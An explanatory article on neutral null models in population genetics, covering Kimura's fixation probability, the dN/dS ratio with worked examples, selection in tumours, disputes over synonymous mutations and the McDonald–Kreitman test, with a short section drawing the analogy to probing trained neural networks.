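# Neutral null models for detecting selection in genomes and in trained neural networks

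## What a test for selection compares, and why it needs a neutral model

Natural selection is one of several processes that change a population's DNA over time. Biologists can seldom watch it happen, so they mostly infer it by comparing DNA sequences with what mutation and chance would have produced without it. This comparison needs a neutral null model, which describes what the data would look like if the selection in question were absent and everything else stayed the same. Geneticists have built statistical tests on such models since the late 1960s. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now have a similar problem when they find structure inside a trained network and want to know whether it came from the training.

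The null model is necessary because a feature can be common, conserved or even useful without selection having favoured it. A DNA variant can become common because it sits close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome. *Neutral Evolution*, a 2018 commentary in the journal eLife, describes hundreds of such neighbours hitchhiking through a population at once, none of which benefits its carriers. Two species can share an identical sequence because they separated recently and few mutations have had time to accumulate. Even a useful feature may have spread without selection. *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate*, a review by de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues, discusses a hypothesis called constructive neutral evolution, in which a feature first spreads as spare capacity that does nothing for the organism. A later neutral change elsewhere makes the organism depend on the feature,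 and selection then preserves it despite having played no part in its origin.

### Mutation, drift and the neutral rate

A mutation is a new change in the DNA of one individual. Its fate depends partly on luck, because some carriers leave many offspring and others leave none for reasons unrelated to the mutation. The resulting change in a variant's frequency is called genetic drift. Drift is weaker in large populations because an accident to one individual matters proportionally less there (Lanfear, Kokko and Eyre-Walker, 2013, *Population size and the rate of evolution*). Most new variants disappear. A few spread to every member of the population, which is called fixation, and the resulting difference between species is a substitution. Selection biases these outcomes. As defined in *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?*, positive selection promotes the spread and fixation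 of beneficial mutations, and purifying (or negative) selection hinders the spread of harmful ones.

How fast do substitutions accumulate with no selection at all? Take a population of N individuals, each with two copies of every chromosome, so that any given site in the DNA exists in 2N copies. Let μ be the probability that one copy mutates at that site in one generation. Each generation then brings 2Nμ new mutations on average. Far enough in the future, every copy of the site will descend from just one of the 2N copies present today, since all the other lines of descent will have died out. Without selection each copy has the same chance of being that ancestor, namely 1/(2N). A new mutation starts as a single copy, so 1/(2N) is also its chance of fixation. The rate of neutral substitution per generation is therefore

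2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

and the population size cancels. With μ at one in 100 million, a population of 10,000 receives 0.0002 new mutations at the site per generation, each with one chance in 20,000 of fixation. A population of a million receives a hundred times as many, each with a hundredth of the chance.

According to Lanfear and colleagues, this result holds even when population size changes or neighbouring sites are under selection. Mutation rates still vary between species, and mammals with short generations tend to have higher rates per year, so their neutral sites also change faster per year. If two species split T generations ago, the proportion of neutral sites that differ between them should be about 2μT, because both lineages accumulate substitutions. With μ as above and T at 2.5 million generations, that is 5% of sites, ignoring sites that changed twice and variation that existed before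 the split.

### What selection does to the odds

For a mutation that does affect survival or reproduction, the standard result is the formula for the probability of fixation that Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived by treating the variant's frequency as a continuous random process. Let one copy of the mutation raise its carrier's fitness by a proportion s, and two copies by 2s. A single new copy then reaches fixation with probability

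u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

As s approaches zero, this becomes 1/(2N), the neutral value. For a beneficial mutation in a large population, it is close to 2s. Strictly, the N in the exponent is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as strongly as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the actual number of individuals, but the examples here treat the two as equal.

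In a population of 10,000, a mutation with an advantage of one part in a thousand has a probability of fixation of about 0.002. That is 40 times the neutral value of 0.00005, and still means that 998 such mutations in every thousand disappear. Dividing u by the neutral value gives, when s is small, 4Ns/(1 − e^(−4Ns)), the rate of substitution relative to neutral mutations. It depends only on the product of N and s, with large consequences for small effects:

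| Effect on fitness, s | Rate relative to neutral, N = 100 | Rate relative to neutral, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.001 | 1.21 | 40 |
| +0.0001 | 1.02 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| −0.001 | 0.81 | practically 0 |

The same harmful mutation almost never reaches fixation in the larger population, but in the smaller one it does so at four-fifths of the neutral rate. The formula is a good approximation. For a population of 1,000 individuals, each with one copy of every chromosome, and a large advantage of 0.1, *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* gives an approximate fixation probability of 0.181 and an exact one of 0.176.

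### The neutral theory and the neutral model

The neutral theory, which is easily confused with a neutral model, is a claim about nature. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), the geneticist Motoo Kimura took the rate at which a few mammalian proteins had changed, scaled it up to the whole genome, and got roughly one nucleotide substitution every two years. J. B. S. Haldane had earlier estimated that selection could drive only about one substitution per 300 generations, because replacing one variant with another through selection requires deaths or lost offspring. Kimura concluded that most of the mutations involved must be nearly neutral. In its mature form, stated in Kimura's *The neutral theory of molecular evolution* (1991), the theory attributes the overwhelming majority of evolutionary changes at the molecular level to the random fixation of selectively equivalent variants.

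From about 1971, the neutral theory's founders accepted that many mutations are harmful and that purifying selection removes them. Their claim was about the changes that remain, not that selection is rare. de Jong and colleagues stress this point, and they also say that Haldane's cost of selection, one of the arguments for the theory, fails against its opponents. They regard the neutral account of the genome as a whole as generally accepted in many species. The account has less support for proteins. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, reports estimates that positive selection caused anywhere from nearly zero to about 90% of amino-acid substitutions, depending on the species, the genes and the method. In Galtier's view, the evidence clearly refutes the claim that most observable changes are neutral, and also proves that drift matters a great deal in protein evolution.

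A neutral model provides a baseline for comparison, and it would still do so if the neutral theory were false. Similarly, you can calculate what a fair coin would do, and test a coin against that, without believing that most coins are fair. Part of the appeal is practical. The population geneticist Matthew Hahn, a critic of the theory, told Quanta Magazine's *Neutral Theory of Evolution Challenged by Evidence for DNA Selection* (2018) that users of a neutral model don't have to estimate several very difficult quantities, such as the strength of selection and whether mutations are dominant or recessive.

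The simplest baseline is strict neutrality, under which no mutation affects fitness. Near neutrality also allows effects small enough that drift largely decides the outcome. The cut-off for "small" is a convention. de Jong and colleagues collect several from papers by the theory's founders, including |s| = 1/(4N) and |s| = 2/N. By Kimura's formula, a harmful mutation at the first cut-off still reaches fixation at 58% of the neutral rate, and one at the second at about 0.3%. These cut-offs differ enough that a reader should check which one a study uses.

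A null model only has to remove the kind of selection under test. *Detecting Selection on Protein Stability through Statistical Mechanical Models* tests whether selection has acted against misfolded shapes of a protein, and its null model keeps selection for the stability of the correct fold. Under that null, the energy of a contact between two amino acids should depend on whether the contact belongs to the correct fold, but not on how often it occurs in misfolded shapes. The observed energies did vary with that frequency. If the null had left out both kinds of selection, selection for a stable fold could have been enough to reject it. Genomics researchers still disagree about which kinds of selection the standard null should keep. *Background selection as null hypothesis in population genomics* argues for including the effect of harmful mutations on the variation around them.

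### The four parts of a test

Every test in the following chapters has the same four parts, as this invented example shows. Suppose two species have nearly the same sequence across a stretch of 200 DNA sites, and a biologist therefore suspects that the stretch does something important.

The first part is the process assumed under the null. Here the biologist assumes that mutations arise at the same rate in this stretch as in its surroundings, and that drift alone determines which of them reach fixation, each independently of the rest. The second part is the reference class, the changes that the biologist assumes are neutral and compares with the suspect ones. Few people know μ and T well enough to calculate 2μT directly, so the biologist counts differences at 1,000 neighbouring sites with no known function and finds 50. For genes, the usual reference class is synonymous changes, which alter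 the DNA but not the protein. *Beginner's Guide on the Use of PAML to Detect Positive Selection*, a manual for a widely used program, treats their rate as the reference point.

The third part is the statistic, a number that summarises the data and that selection would push in a known direction. Here it is the count of differences in the suspect stretch. The neighbours differ at 5% of sites, so the null predicts 10 differences, and the biologist finds 2. The fourth part is the rejection rule, which the biologist must set before looking at the data. In this case, the biologist will reject the null if it gives a probability below 5% for a count as low as the one observed or lower. Counts of independent rare events follow the Poisson distribution, so with a mean of 10 the probability of two or fewer differences is about 0.003. Allowing for chance error in the reference count of 50 raises it to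 about 0.005, which is still below 5%, so the biologist rejects the null.

If the stretch has only 40 sites, the null predicts just two differences, and the two species would match at every site about 14% of the time. Even a perfect match therefore can't lead to a rejection on the low side. A test's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there, and here the power to detect purifying selection is zero. Under this rule, perfect conservation counts as evidence only when the stretch has about 60 sites or more.

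### What each outcome allows one to conclude

A rejection means that the data would be improbable if every assumption in the null model held. Selection is one way for an assumption to fail. In the example, a low local mutation rate or a reference class under positive selection would also produce a rejection. Drummond and Suchard (2008), in *Fully Bayesian tests of neutrality using genealogical summary statistics*, note more generally that most neutrality tests make assumptions about both mutation and population size, so a rejection may be due to either. A rejection of strict neutrality also leaves open which kind of selection was at work, unless the statistic separates them. de Jong and colleagues point out that many popular arguments against the neutral theory refute only strict neutrality, which the theory does not assert and which purifying selection alone is enough to refute. A rejection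 also does not identify what a feature is for.

Failing to reject the null shows only that the data are compatible with it, though people often conclude more. The data may also be compatible with many other models. The sample may be too small to detect selection, as with the 40 sites, or the null may be poorly suited to detecting the kind of selection of interest. In *Identification of positive selection in genes is greatly improved*, Bloom (2017) argues that the most common null for genes, in which protein-changing and synonymous mutations reach fixation at equal rates, is unrealistic and has limited power to detect many interesting forms of selection.

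Selection itself may also leave a pattern close to the neutral one. Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, used laboratory measurements of mutational effects to estimate that around 1% of protein-changing mutations are beneficial, far more than most geneticists had thought. Mutations that common and that beneficial should make up most substitutions. The proposed explanation for why they do not, as the University of Michigan summarises it, is that the environment keeps changing before beneficial mutations reach fixation, so they rise in frequency and then fall again. If that is right, long-term sequence data can look neutral even in a population constantly under selection. To claim more than that neutrality was "not rejected", a study has to report how large an effect it would probably have detected.

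### The same question for a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An input such as an image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The network's architecture is the number of layers, their widths and how they are connected.

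The weights begin as random draws, a step called initialisation. Training then changes them. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on a batch of examples, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

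new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

and repeats this, often many thousands of times. The information about the task that reaches the weights through this gradient is the training signal.

To find out what a network represents, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property from the activations. Suppose a probe can tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural 90% of the time. Like the two differences in 200 sites before the neighbours were counted, that score can't be interpreted without a comparison. The words themselves carry the information, layers of random weights may pass much of it along, and the probe also learns. A probe on an untrained network might therefore score far below 90%, or only just below it.

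For DNA, the expected value comes from a short derivation and a reference class. Neural networks have no agreed counterpart to the neutral substitution rate, and calling a weight or a circuit "selected" can mean more than one thing. But the question has the same form: what would a structure inside a trained network have looked like if the training signal had not shaped it?

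## The dN/dS ratio, which compares silent and protein-changing substitutions

Within a protein-coding gene, biologists can use silent mutations, which leave the protein's amino acids unchanged, as a reference class. A cell reads a gene three DNA letters at a time, and each group of three, called a codon, specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. There are 64 codons but only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. For example, TTT and TTC both specify phenylalanine, so a mutation from one to the other is silent, or synonymous. A mutation from GAG to GTG replaces glutamic acid with valine, so it is nonsynonymous.

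Selection acts mainly at the protein level, as the *Beginner's Guide on the Use of PAML to Detect Positive Selection* notes, so it should have little effect on silent changes. Silent and protein-changing substitutions are interspersed within a gene, often in the same codon, so they share the local mutation rate and the time since the two species split. In the earlier example of a conserved stretch of 200 sites, a low local mutation rate could have caused the rejection. In the dN/dS ratio, it would lower both counts and largely cancel out.

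The dN/dS ratio, also written ω, is the number of nonsynonymous substitutions per nonsynonymous site divided by the number of synonymous substitutions per synonymous site. If protein changes reach fixation as often as silent ones, ω is 1. Purifying selection lowers it and positive selection raises it.

### Calculating ω

Mutation counts must be divided by the number of sites because most random mutations in a gene change the protein. Nei and Gojobori published a simple way to count sites in 1986, which considers every possible single-letter change to each codon. In TTT, any change to the first or second letter alters the amino acid, as do two of the three possible changes to the third. The codon therefore contributes one-third of a synonymous site and two and two-thirds nonsynonymous sites. In GGT, every change to the third letter is silent, so that letter counts as one synonymous site. Adding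 up the sites from all the codons gives the totals for the gene.

Take an invented gene of 300 codons, or 900 sites, of which 675 are nonsynonymous and 225 synonymous. Two species differ at 20 of the nonsynonymous sites and 30 of the synonymous ones. These counts miss some substitutions, because a site that changed twice shows one difference at most. The Jukes–Cantor correction estimates the true number by assuming that each letter is equally likely to change into any of the other three. Under that assumption, two sequences that have been separate for a very long time still match at a quarter of their sites by chance, and an observed proportion of differences p corresponds to

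d = −(3/4) × ln(1 − 4p/3)

substitutions per site.

| | Nonsynonymous | Synonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 675 | 225 |
| Differences | 20 | 30 |
| Proportion that differ, p | 0.030 | 0.133 |
| Substitutions per site, d | 0.030 | 0.147 |

Dividing 0.030 by 0.147 gives an ω of about 0.21, compared with 0.22 without the correction. The correction matters more for species that separated longer ago, and it breaks down as p approaches three-quarters.

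Protein changes have thus accumulated in this gene at about a fifth of the rate of silent ones. One possibility is that 79% of nonsynonymous mutations are harmful enough for selection to remove them all, and the rest are neutral. Another is that every nonsynonymous mutation is slightly harmful, since a 4Ns of about −2.6 for all of them would give the same ω by the formula for relative rates in the previous chapter. The total could also include a few beneficial substitutions. The ratio alone can't separate these cases, which is why the McDonald–Kreitman test adds data on variation within species.

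### Codon models and the test of ω = 1

The counting method assumes that all mutations are equally likely. In most genomes, changes between A and G or between C and T (transitions) are more frequent than the other changes (transversions). The only silent change to TTT is a transition at the third position. If it happens four times as often as each of the two alternatives there, two-thirds of the mutations at that position are silent, rather than the one-third that the counting method assumes. Suppose that, with such weights, the invented gene had 270 synonymous sites and 630 nonsynonymous ones. Its ω would then be 0.27. If a gene with the same numbers of sites were under no selection, the counting method would give it an ω of about 0.78, and a researcher might wrongly report purifying selection.

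Codon models deal with this by describing the rate of change from every codon to every other. Hedge and Wilson (2016), in *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes*, set out a common version, which has a table of 61 by 61 rates (the three codons that end a protein are left out). Let f be the frequency of the codon that results from the change, and κ the rate of transitions relative to transversions. The rate is then proportional to:

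- f for a synonymous transversion
- κf for a synonymous transition
- ωf for a nonsynonymous transversion
- ωκf for a nonsynonymous transition
- zero if the two codons differ at more than one position.

A program uses these rates and a family tree of the species to find the values of ω, κ and the branch lengths that make the observed sequences most probable. That probability is the model's likelihood. To test for selection, the program fits the model twice, once with ω fixed at 1 (the null) and once with ω free. The free model always fits at least as well. If the null is true, twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods should follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

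The counts from the invented gene allow a stripped-down version of this likelihood-ratio test. If ω were 1, each of the 50 differences would have a probability of 675/900, or 0.75, of being nonsynonymous, so the expected counts are 37.5 and 12.5. The best-fitting probability is 20/50. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is

2 × [20 × ln(20/37.5) + 30 × ln(30/12.5)] ≈ 27.4

which is far above 3.84. The gene is under purifying selection, unless the mutation model or the reference class is wrong.

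### Selection on a few codons

Neutrality is much harder to reject on the high side, where ω is above 1. Suppose 5% of a gene's codons are under strong positive selection, with an ω of 4, and the other 95% are under purifying selection, with an ω of 0.1. The average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.3. A test on the whole gene would indicate purifying selection and miss the positive selection. With these values, nearly a quarter of the codons would have to be under positive selection before the average rose above 1. Averaging over time also hides positive selection that was strong on one branch of the tree and absent from the others.

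One remedy is to choose the codons in advance. *Genetic Variation at Exon 2 of the MHC Class II DQB Locus*, a study of an immune gene in blue whales, calculated ω separately for the codons that form the protein's binding region. The researchers identified these codons from the human version of the gene. Choosing codons in advance works only when someone already knows which part of the protein to examine.

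Site models do not need that knowledge, because they let ω differ between codons and estimate the proportion in each class. *Is Hepatitis Delta infections important in Brazil?* uses a null model with one class of fully conserved codons (ω = 0) and one of neutral codons (ω = 1). The alternative model adds a class with ω above 1. The null model includes purifying selection and leaves out only positive selection, so conservation alone can't cause a rejection.

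Branch models let ω differ between lineages instead. *Diversifying selection and host adaptation in two endosymbiont genomes* tested, gene by gene, whether one of three bacterial lineages had a different ω from the other two. Rejecting equal ω does not establish positive selection, since weakened purifying selection in one lineage would also raise its ω. Branch-site models combine the two approaches to test whether ω exceeded 1 for some codons on some branches. They can detect short episodes of selection at a few sites, but the result sometimes depends on so few substitutions that small errors in the mutation model can badly distort it.

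### Counting selected mutations in tumours

Cancer provides a large test of the method. A tumour grows from cells that accumulate mutations during a person's life. Driver mutations help these cells multiply or survive, and the rest are called passengers. Across many patients, a gene with driver mutations should therefore have more nonsynonymous mutations than we would expect from its synonymous mutations.

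Martincorena, Raine and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*, applied dN/dS to 7,664 tumours of 29 types. Each difference between a tumour and the patient's inherited genome is a new mutation. Typically fewer than one site in 100,000 has mutated, so repeated mutations at the same site are not a concern. The difficulty is that the mutation process varies with the cause of the damage. Sunlight and tobacco smoke, for example, favour different letter changes next to different neighbouring letters.

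Martincorena and colleagues' model has 192 mutation rates because it distinguishes six types of letter change, 16 combinations of neighboring letters, and the two strands of the DNA, which cells repair differently. For each kind of mutation, the expected number of nonsynonymous mutations is the product of the overall mutation density, the relative rate of that kind, the number of sites where it would change the protein, and ω, the dN/dS ratio. The team also tested simpler models on mutations simulated without selection, for which ω should be 1. Some estimates were far enough from 1 to suggest considerable positive or negative selection. An earlier study of breast cancer had found an ω of about 0.82 and concluded that weak purifying selection was at work. Martincorena and colleagues attribute that value to the study's simple mutation model.

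The mutation rate also varies from gene to gene. To test how much this matters, the team took 107 genomes of melanoma, a skin cancer, removed the mutations in the coding parts of known driver genes, and moved each remaining mutation to a random nearby position with the same neighbouring letters. This kept the real variation in mutation rates but left no selection in the data. A model with a uniform mutation rate across genes still reported 368 genes under selection. A model that estimated each gene's rate from its own synonymous mutations reported none, but it has little power when a gene has few such mutations. The team's preferred model, dNdScv, also reported none. It combines each gene's synonymous count with a prediction based on how the DNA in that region is packaged, giving the count more weight when there are enough mutations.

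In the real tumours, dNdScv identified 179 genes under positive selection at a false discovery rate of 5%, so about 5% of them should be false positives. Just over half of the 179 were already in a standard catalogue of cancer genes.

The ratio also gives an estimate of how many mutations selection favoured. Suppose that a gene would have E nonsynonymous mutations without selection. The observed number is then ωE, the excess is (ω − 1)E, and the selected share is

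(ω − 1)E / ωE = (ω − 1)/ω

For 369 known cancer genes in 689 breast cancers, the dN/dS ratio (ω) was 1.95, so about 49% of the nonsynonymous mutations in those genes were drivers. The calculation does not identify which ones. In a separate set of 560 breast cancers, specialists had already reviewed the mutations by hand and marked 579 as likely drivers. The same calculation gave an estimate of 669 drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 508 to 815.

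Across all genes and most cancer types, tumours averaged about four selected coding substitutions each, around half of them outside the 369 known cancer genes. This estimate is more sensitive to errors in the mutation model than the one for known cancer genes, because ω across the whole genome was only 1.059, which makes the selected share 5.6%. If the model had inflated ω by just 0.02, the true share would be 3.8%. The genome-wide estimate used a different mutation model with 3,072 rates, which accounts for two neighbouring letters on each side.

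### Harmless mutations or ineffective selection

The formula also assumes that purifying selection is negligible. If it had removed 10% of the nonsynonymous mutations before sequencing, an ω of 1.059 would imply a driver share of 15%, almost three times the formula's estimate.

Martincorena and colleagues argue that the assumption is nearly true. The spread of ω across genes almost exactly matched a simulation with no selection. They estimate that purifying selection removed fewer than one coding substitution per tumour, and that only about 0.14% of genes had an ω of 0.75 or less for protein-altering mutations in regions with the normal number of gene copies. No single gene was significantly below 1, even when they tested only 1,734 genes that cells need to survive and grow. For most genes, the data were sufficient to detect an ω below 0.5 for mutations that swap one amino acid for another,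 but less so for mutations that cut the protein short. The main exception was in essential genes with only one copy left in the tumour, where about a third of the mutations that introduced an early stop were missing.

One explanation is that tumour cells tolerate most mutations, partly because they usually have a second copy of the gene. In *Most cancers carry a substantial deleterious load due to Hill-Robertson interference*, Tilk, Tkachenko and colleagues (2022) propose instead that many of these mutations are harmful but that selection can't remove them. Tumour cells do not exchange DNA through sexual reproduction, so every mutation stays attached to the others in its cell line. A harmful mutation in the same cell as a strong driver mutation spreads with it. Harmful mutations can also build up because chance eliminates the cell lines with the fewest. Both processes become more important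 as the number of mutations grows.

If this explanation is right, purifying selection should be visible in tumours with few mutations. Tilk and colleagues sorted 10,288 tumours by total number of substitutions. For the null, they moved each mutation to another position in the same gene with the same neighbouring letters, keeping the patient and the letter change. They divided the observed counts of nonsynonymous and synonymous mutations by the corresponding counts from these permutations. Outside driver genes, ω was about 0.56 in tumours with three or fewer substitutions and about 0.93 in those with more than ten. In driver genes, it fell from about 2.7 to about 1.16 as the number of substitutions rose, so positive selection also appeared weaker in heavily mutated tumours. These tumours had higher activity in genes that help fold or destroy damaged proteins, which would make sense if the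 surviving mutations were harmful.

The value of 0.56 rests on only 168 mutations. *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology*, a review of selection in tumours, lists low power in tumours with few mutations among the method's limits. Tilk and colleagues checked for this by drawing equally small samples from tumours with more than ten substitutions, and only 1.7% of the samples had an ω below 0.56. Another concern is contamination by inherited variants mistaken for tumour mutations. These lower ω because selection has already removed many nonsynonymous variants from the inherited genome. Martincorena and colleagues found that 5% contamination was enough to create a clear false signal of purifying selection, and they found signs of heavy contamination in several public datasets. Contamination would matter most where real mutations are few, but Tilk and colleagues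 report that their pattern remains after a check for it.

Their results make it hard to treat an ω near 1 as proof that mutations are harmless. The ratio measures the effect of selection on mutations, and selection may have little effect on harmful mutations that are inherited together with beneficial ones. But the pattern itself is not settled, since *Genome-level selection in tumors as a universal marker of resistance to therapy* describes nearly the opposite, with purifying selection becoming detectable as tumours accumulate many mutations.

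The extent of purifying selection is also disputed. Bányai, Trexler and colleagues (2021), in *Use of signals of positive and negative selection to distinguish cancer genes*, report numerous genes under strong purifying selection in tumours. *The dynamics of mutational selection in cutaneous squamous carcinogenesis* says recent evidence shows that it is widespread. The clearest individual cases come from healthy tissue. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, sequenced 239 genes in cheek swabs from 1,042 people, using a method that can detect mutations present in single cells. They found nine genes under significant purifying selection. In 17 essential genes together, ω for protein-shortening mutations was 0.69, while most other genes still looked close to neutral. Martincorena, a senior member of this team too, had found no genes under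 significant purifying selection in 2017, so that earlier result may have been at least partly due to a lack of statistical power.

### Double mutations and uneven silent rates

Inaccurate mutation models also distort comparisons between species. Most codon models, including the one above, set the rate of simultaneous changes at two positions in a codon to zero, so they treat a change from ACC to AGG as two separate substitutions. But a single copying error can change several neighbouring letters, and these multi-nucleotide mutations make up roughly 1–3% of all mutations. On a short branch of the tree, two independent substitutions in one codon are very unlikely unless the nonsynonymous rate is high, so the estimate of ω is inflated when a single mutation caused both changes. This can produce false positives. Many models also assume that the synonymous rate is constant along the gene, which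 is nearly always false and produces false positives too.

Lucaci, Zehr and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of both assumptions in *Evolutionary Shortcuts via Multinucleotide Substitutions and Their Impact on Natural Selection Analyses*. BUSTED tests whether ω is above 1 at some sites on some branches, and they ran four versions of it on 21 sets of sequences that earlier researchers had used to develop and compare such tests.

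| Version of the test | Positive results out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 14 |
| With varying synonymous rates | 13 |
| With multi-nucleotide changes | 12 |
| With both | 9 |

Each correction alone removed only one or two positive results, but together they removed five. The five were the genes for rhodopsin and β-globin, a set of mammalian mitochondrial genes, one influenza gene and one HIV gene. A more complex model can also miss real selection, but Lucaci and colleagues found in simulations that reduced power did not explain the drop. Varying synonymous rates improved the fit for all 21 sets, while adding multi-nucleotide changes improved it further for only 12. When they weighted the model versions by fit, β-globin became positive again, bringing the total to ten. Nobody knows which of these genes were actually under positive selection, so the experiment can't give an error rate. But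 a positive result from the standard test alone is weak evidence, and they recommend that researchers routinely consider both corrections.

### Sequences from one population

The theory behind ω concerns substitutions, but researchers often apply the ratio to sequences from a single population, especially of bacteria or viruses, where most differences are variants that may still disappear. In *The Population Genetics of dN/dS*, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2008) worked out what to expect in that case and confirmed it with simulations.

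Purifying selection lowers ω less within a population than between species, because it has not yet had time to remove all the harmful variants. Selection strong enough to bring ω close to zero between species still leaves it at about 0.1 within a population. An ω of 0.1 would therefore indicate strong purifying selection if the sequences came from one population, but much weaker selection if they came from different species.

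As positive selection becomes stronger, the ratio within a population first rises above 1, then peaks and falls back below 1. A very beneficial variant spreads so quickly that two individuals picked at random will probably both have it, and so will not differ at that site. In this model, only positive selection gives a ratio above 1, but either positive or purifying selection can give a ratio below 1. Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin give the example of the typhoid bacterium, for which two studies had found values near 1 among strains and concluded that drift dominates its evolution. Strong positive selection or moderate purifying selection could have produced the same values.

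*Multi-Parameter Genomic Evolution of SARS-CoV-2 Across Ten US States*, a study of the virus that causes COVID-19, cites earlier work in which the ratio rose from about 0.48 to 0.99 between two phases of the pandemic. The study's own sequences all come from one viral population, so it uses the ratio only to compare phases and states, and does not treat 1 as the boundary between purifying and positive selection. According to Martincorena and colleagues, this limitation largely does not apply to tumours, because researchers compare each tumour with its ancestral genome and not with another member of the same population.

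### Whether silent changes are neutral

All of these tests depend on synonymous changes being close to neutral, but some are not. A silent mutation can alter how the cell cuts and joins the gene's RNA copy, how long that copy lasts, or how quickly the cell turns it into protein. In the tumour data, the cancer gene TP53 had 6.8 times as many synonymous mutations as expected. More than half were at a single site, where they disrupt the cutting and joining of the RNA. Martincorena and colleagues found no other gene with a convincing excess, and estimate that synonymous mutations make up less than 5% of all drivers.

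In 2022, Shen and colleagues reported that about three-quarters of the synonymous mutations they made in 21 yeast genes reduced fitness. They had made thousands of single-letter changes in these genes and grown the altered strains in competition with an unaltered one. The spread of fitness effects was similar for synonymous and nonsynonymous mutations. If these results held widely, dS would no longer be a neutral baseline.

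Kruglyak, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Insufficient evidence for non-neutrality of synonymous mutations*, object that the experiment had no suitable control. To make the mutants, Shen and colleagues deleted 150 letters from each gene and then inserted altered versions. Both steps can cause unintended mutations elsewhere in the genome. The unaltered strain was made by repairing only one of the 21 genes, and it came from a single colony. Researchers would be unlikely to pick a colony that looked unhealthy, whereas each mutant's score was an average over many colonies, including unhealthy ones. A neutral mutation could therefore appear slightly harmful. The typical measured effect was small, with a median fitness of 0.988 relative to the unaltered strain. When Shen and colleagues rebuilt some of the mutants and grew them separately, those with the smallest effects had a median fitness of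 0.997. The critics say that these results do not disprove the original claim but offer little support for it.

Shen and colleagues later repeated the work with better controls. They accepted that they had overestimated the size of the effects but maintained that most synonymous mutations are not neutral, according to Rao, Sokirniy and colleagues (2026) in *Synonymous mutations in essential genes infrequently produce fitness effects*. Rao and colleagues ran their own experiment in human cells, targeting 8,558 possible synonymous mutations in 128 essential genes. Synonymous mutations affected growth about 38 times less often than mutations that swap an amino acid (95% confidence interval 22 to 81). The experiment left out the sites closest to where the cell cuts and joins RNA, which excludes one of the known ways a silent mutation can matter. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing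 Evolutionary Theory*, a recent review, describes the question as still open and cites experiments in bacteria where synonymous changes affected growth in some conditions.

Few laboratory growth experiments could detect a disadvantage of one part in a thousand, yet by Kimura's formula a disadvantage that small can prevent nearly all substitutions. A mutation that shows no effect in the laboratory may therefore not be neutral over evolutionary time. Comparisons between species, however, are strong evidence that silent and protein-changing mutations differ in their effects. Between the bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Salmonella enterica*, the average ω is about 0.06, according to figures in Martincorena and colleagues, whereas it would be near 1 if selection had acted equally on both kinds of mutation.

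Weaker selection on silent changes could still distort a test's result. If purifying selection removed 20% of the synonymous changes in a gene and the true ω were 0.9, the measured value would be 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, which would falsely suggest positive selection. The error would be smaller if the selection acted on the RNA, because nonsynonymous mutations alter the RNA too and selection would also remove some of them. Errors of this size could change the conclusion when the measured ω is slightly above 1, but not when it is 0.06 or 10.

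## The McDonald–Kreitman test, which compares variation within and between species

The invented gene in the previous chapter had an ω of 0.21, which does not show whether any of its substitutions were beneficial. The McDonald–Kreitman test helps to find out by comparing polymorphism, which is variation among members of one species, with divergence, which is the fixed differences between species. Strongly harmful mutations add little to either. Beneficial mutations spread quickly, so a sample from a living population includes few that are still spreading, but they accumulate as differences between species. If protein changes make up a larger share of the divergence than of the polymorphism, positive selection is a likely reason.

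The invented gene had 20 nonsynonymous and 30 synonymous differences between two species. Suppose a biologist sequences it in many members of one species and finds 16 nonsynonymous and 24 synonymous polymorphisms. The ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous changes is two to three both within and between species, so nothing suggests positive selection. If the biologist instead finds only 4 nonsynonymous polymorphisms alongside the 24 synonymous ones, the 30 synonymous differences between species should come with 5 nonsynonymous differences. There are 20, which is 15 more than expected. The value of ω is 0.21 in both scenarios because it doesn't take polymorphisms into account.

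### Why the mutation rate cancels out

Let the gene have Ln nonsynonymous sites and Ls synonymous sites, with a mutation rate of μ per site per generation. All synonymous mutations are neutral under the null. A share f of the nonsynonymous mutations is also neutral, and the rest are so harmful that selection removes them almost at once. If the species split T generations ago, the expected numbers of fixed differences are

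Dn = 2μT × f × Ln and Ds = 2μT × Ls

The copies of the gene in a sample from one species are also related by a family tree. Let B be the total length of its branches in generations. Mutations on those branches produce the polymorphisms, so their expected numbers are

Pn = μB × f × Ln and Ps = μB × Ls

Dividing gives Dn/Ds = Pn/Ps = f × Ln/Ls. The mutation rate, the time since the split and the shape of the family tree all cancel. The share of strongly harmful mutations, 1 − f, lowers both ratios equally, so it cannot cause a difference between them. Ln/Ls is also the same in both ratios, so the biologist does not need to count sites.

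The neutrality index, NI, is (Pn/Ps)/(Dn/Ds). It is 1 under the null and falls below 1 when there is an excess of nonsynonymous divergence. Without positive selection, the expected value of Dn is Ds × Pn/Ps. Treating everything above that as the work of positive selection gives α, the estimated share of nonsynonymous substitutions that positive selection fixed:

α = 1 − (Ds × Pn)/(Dn × Ps) = 1 − NI

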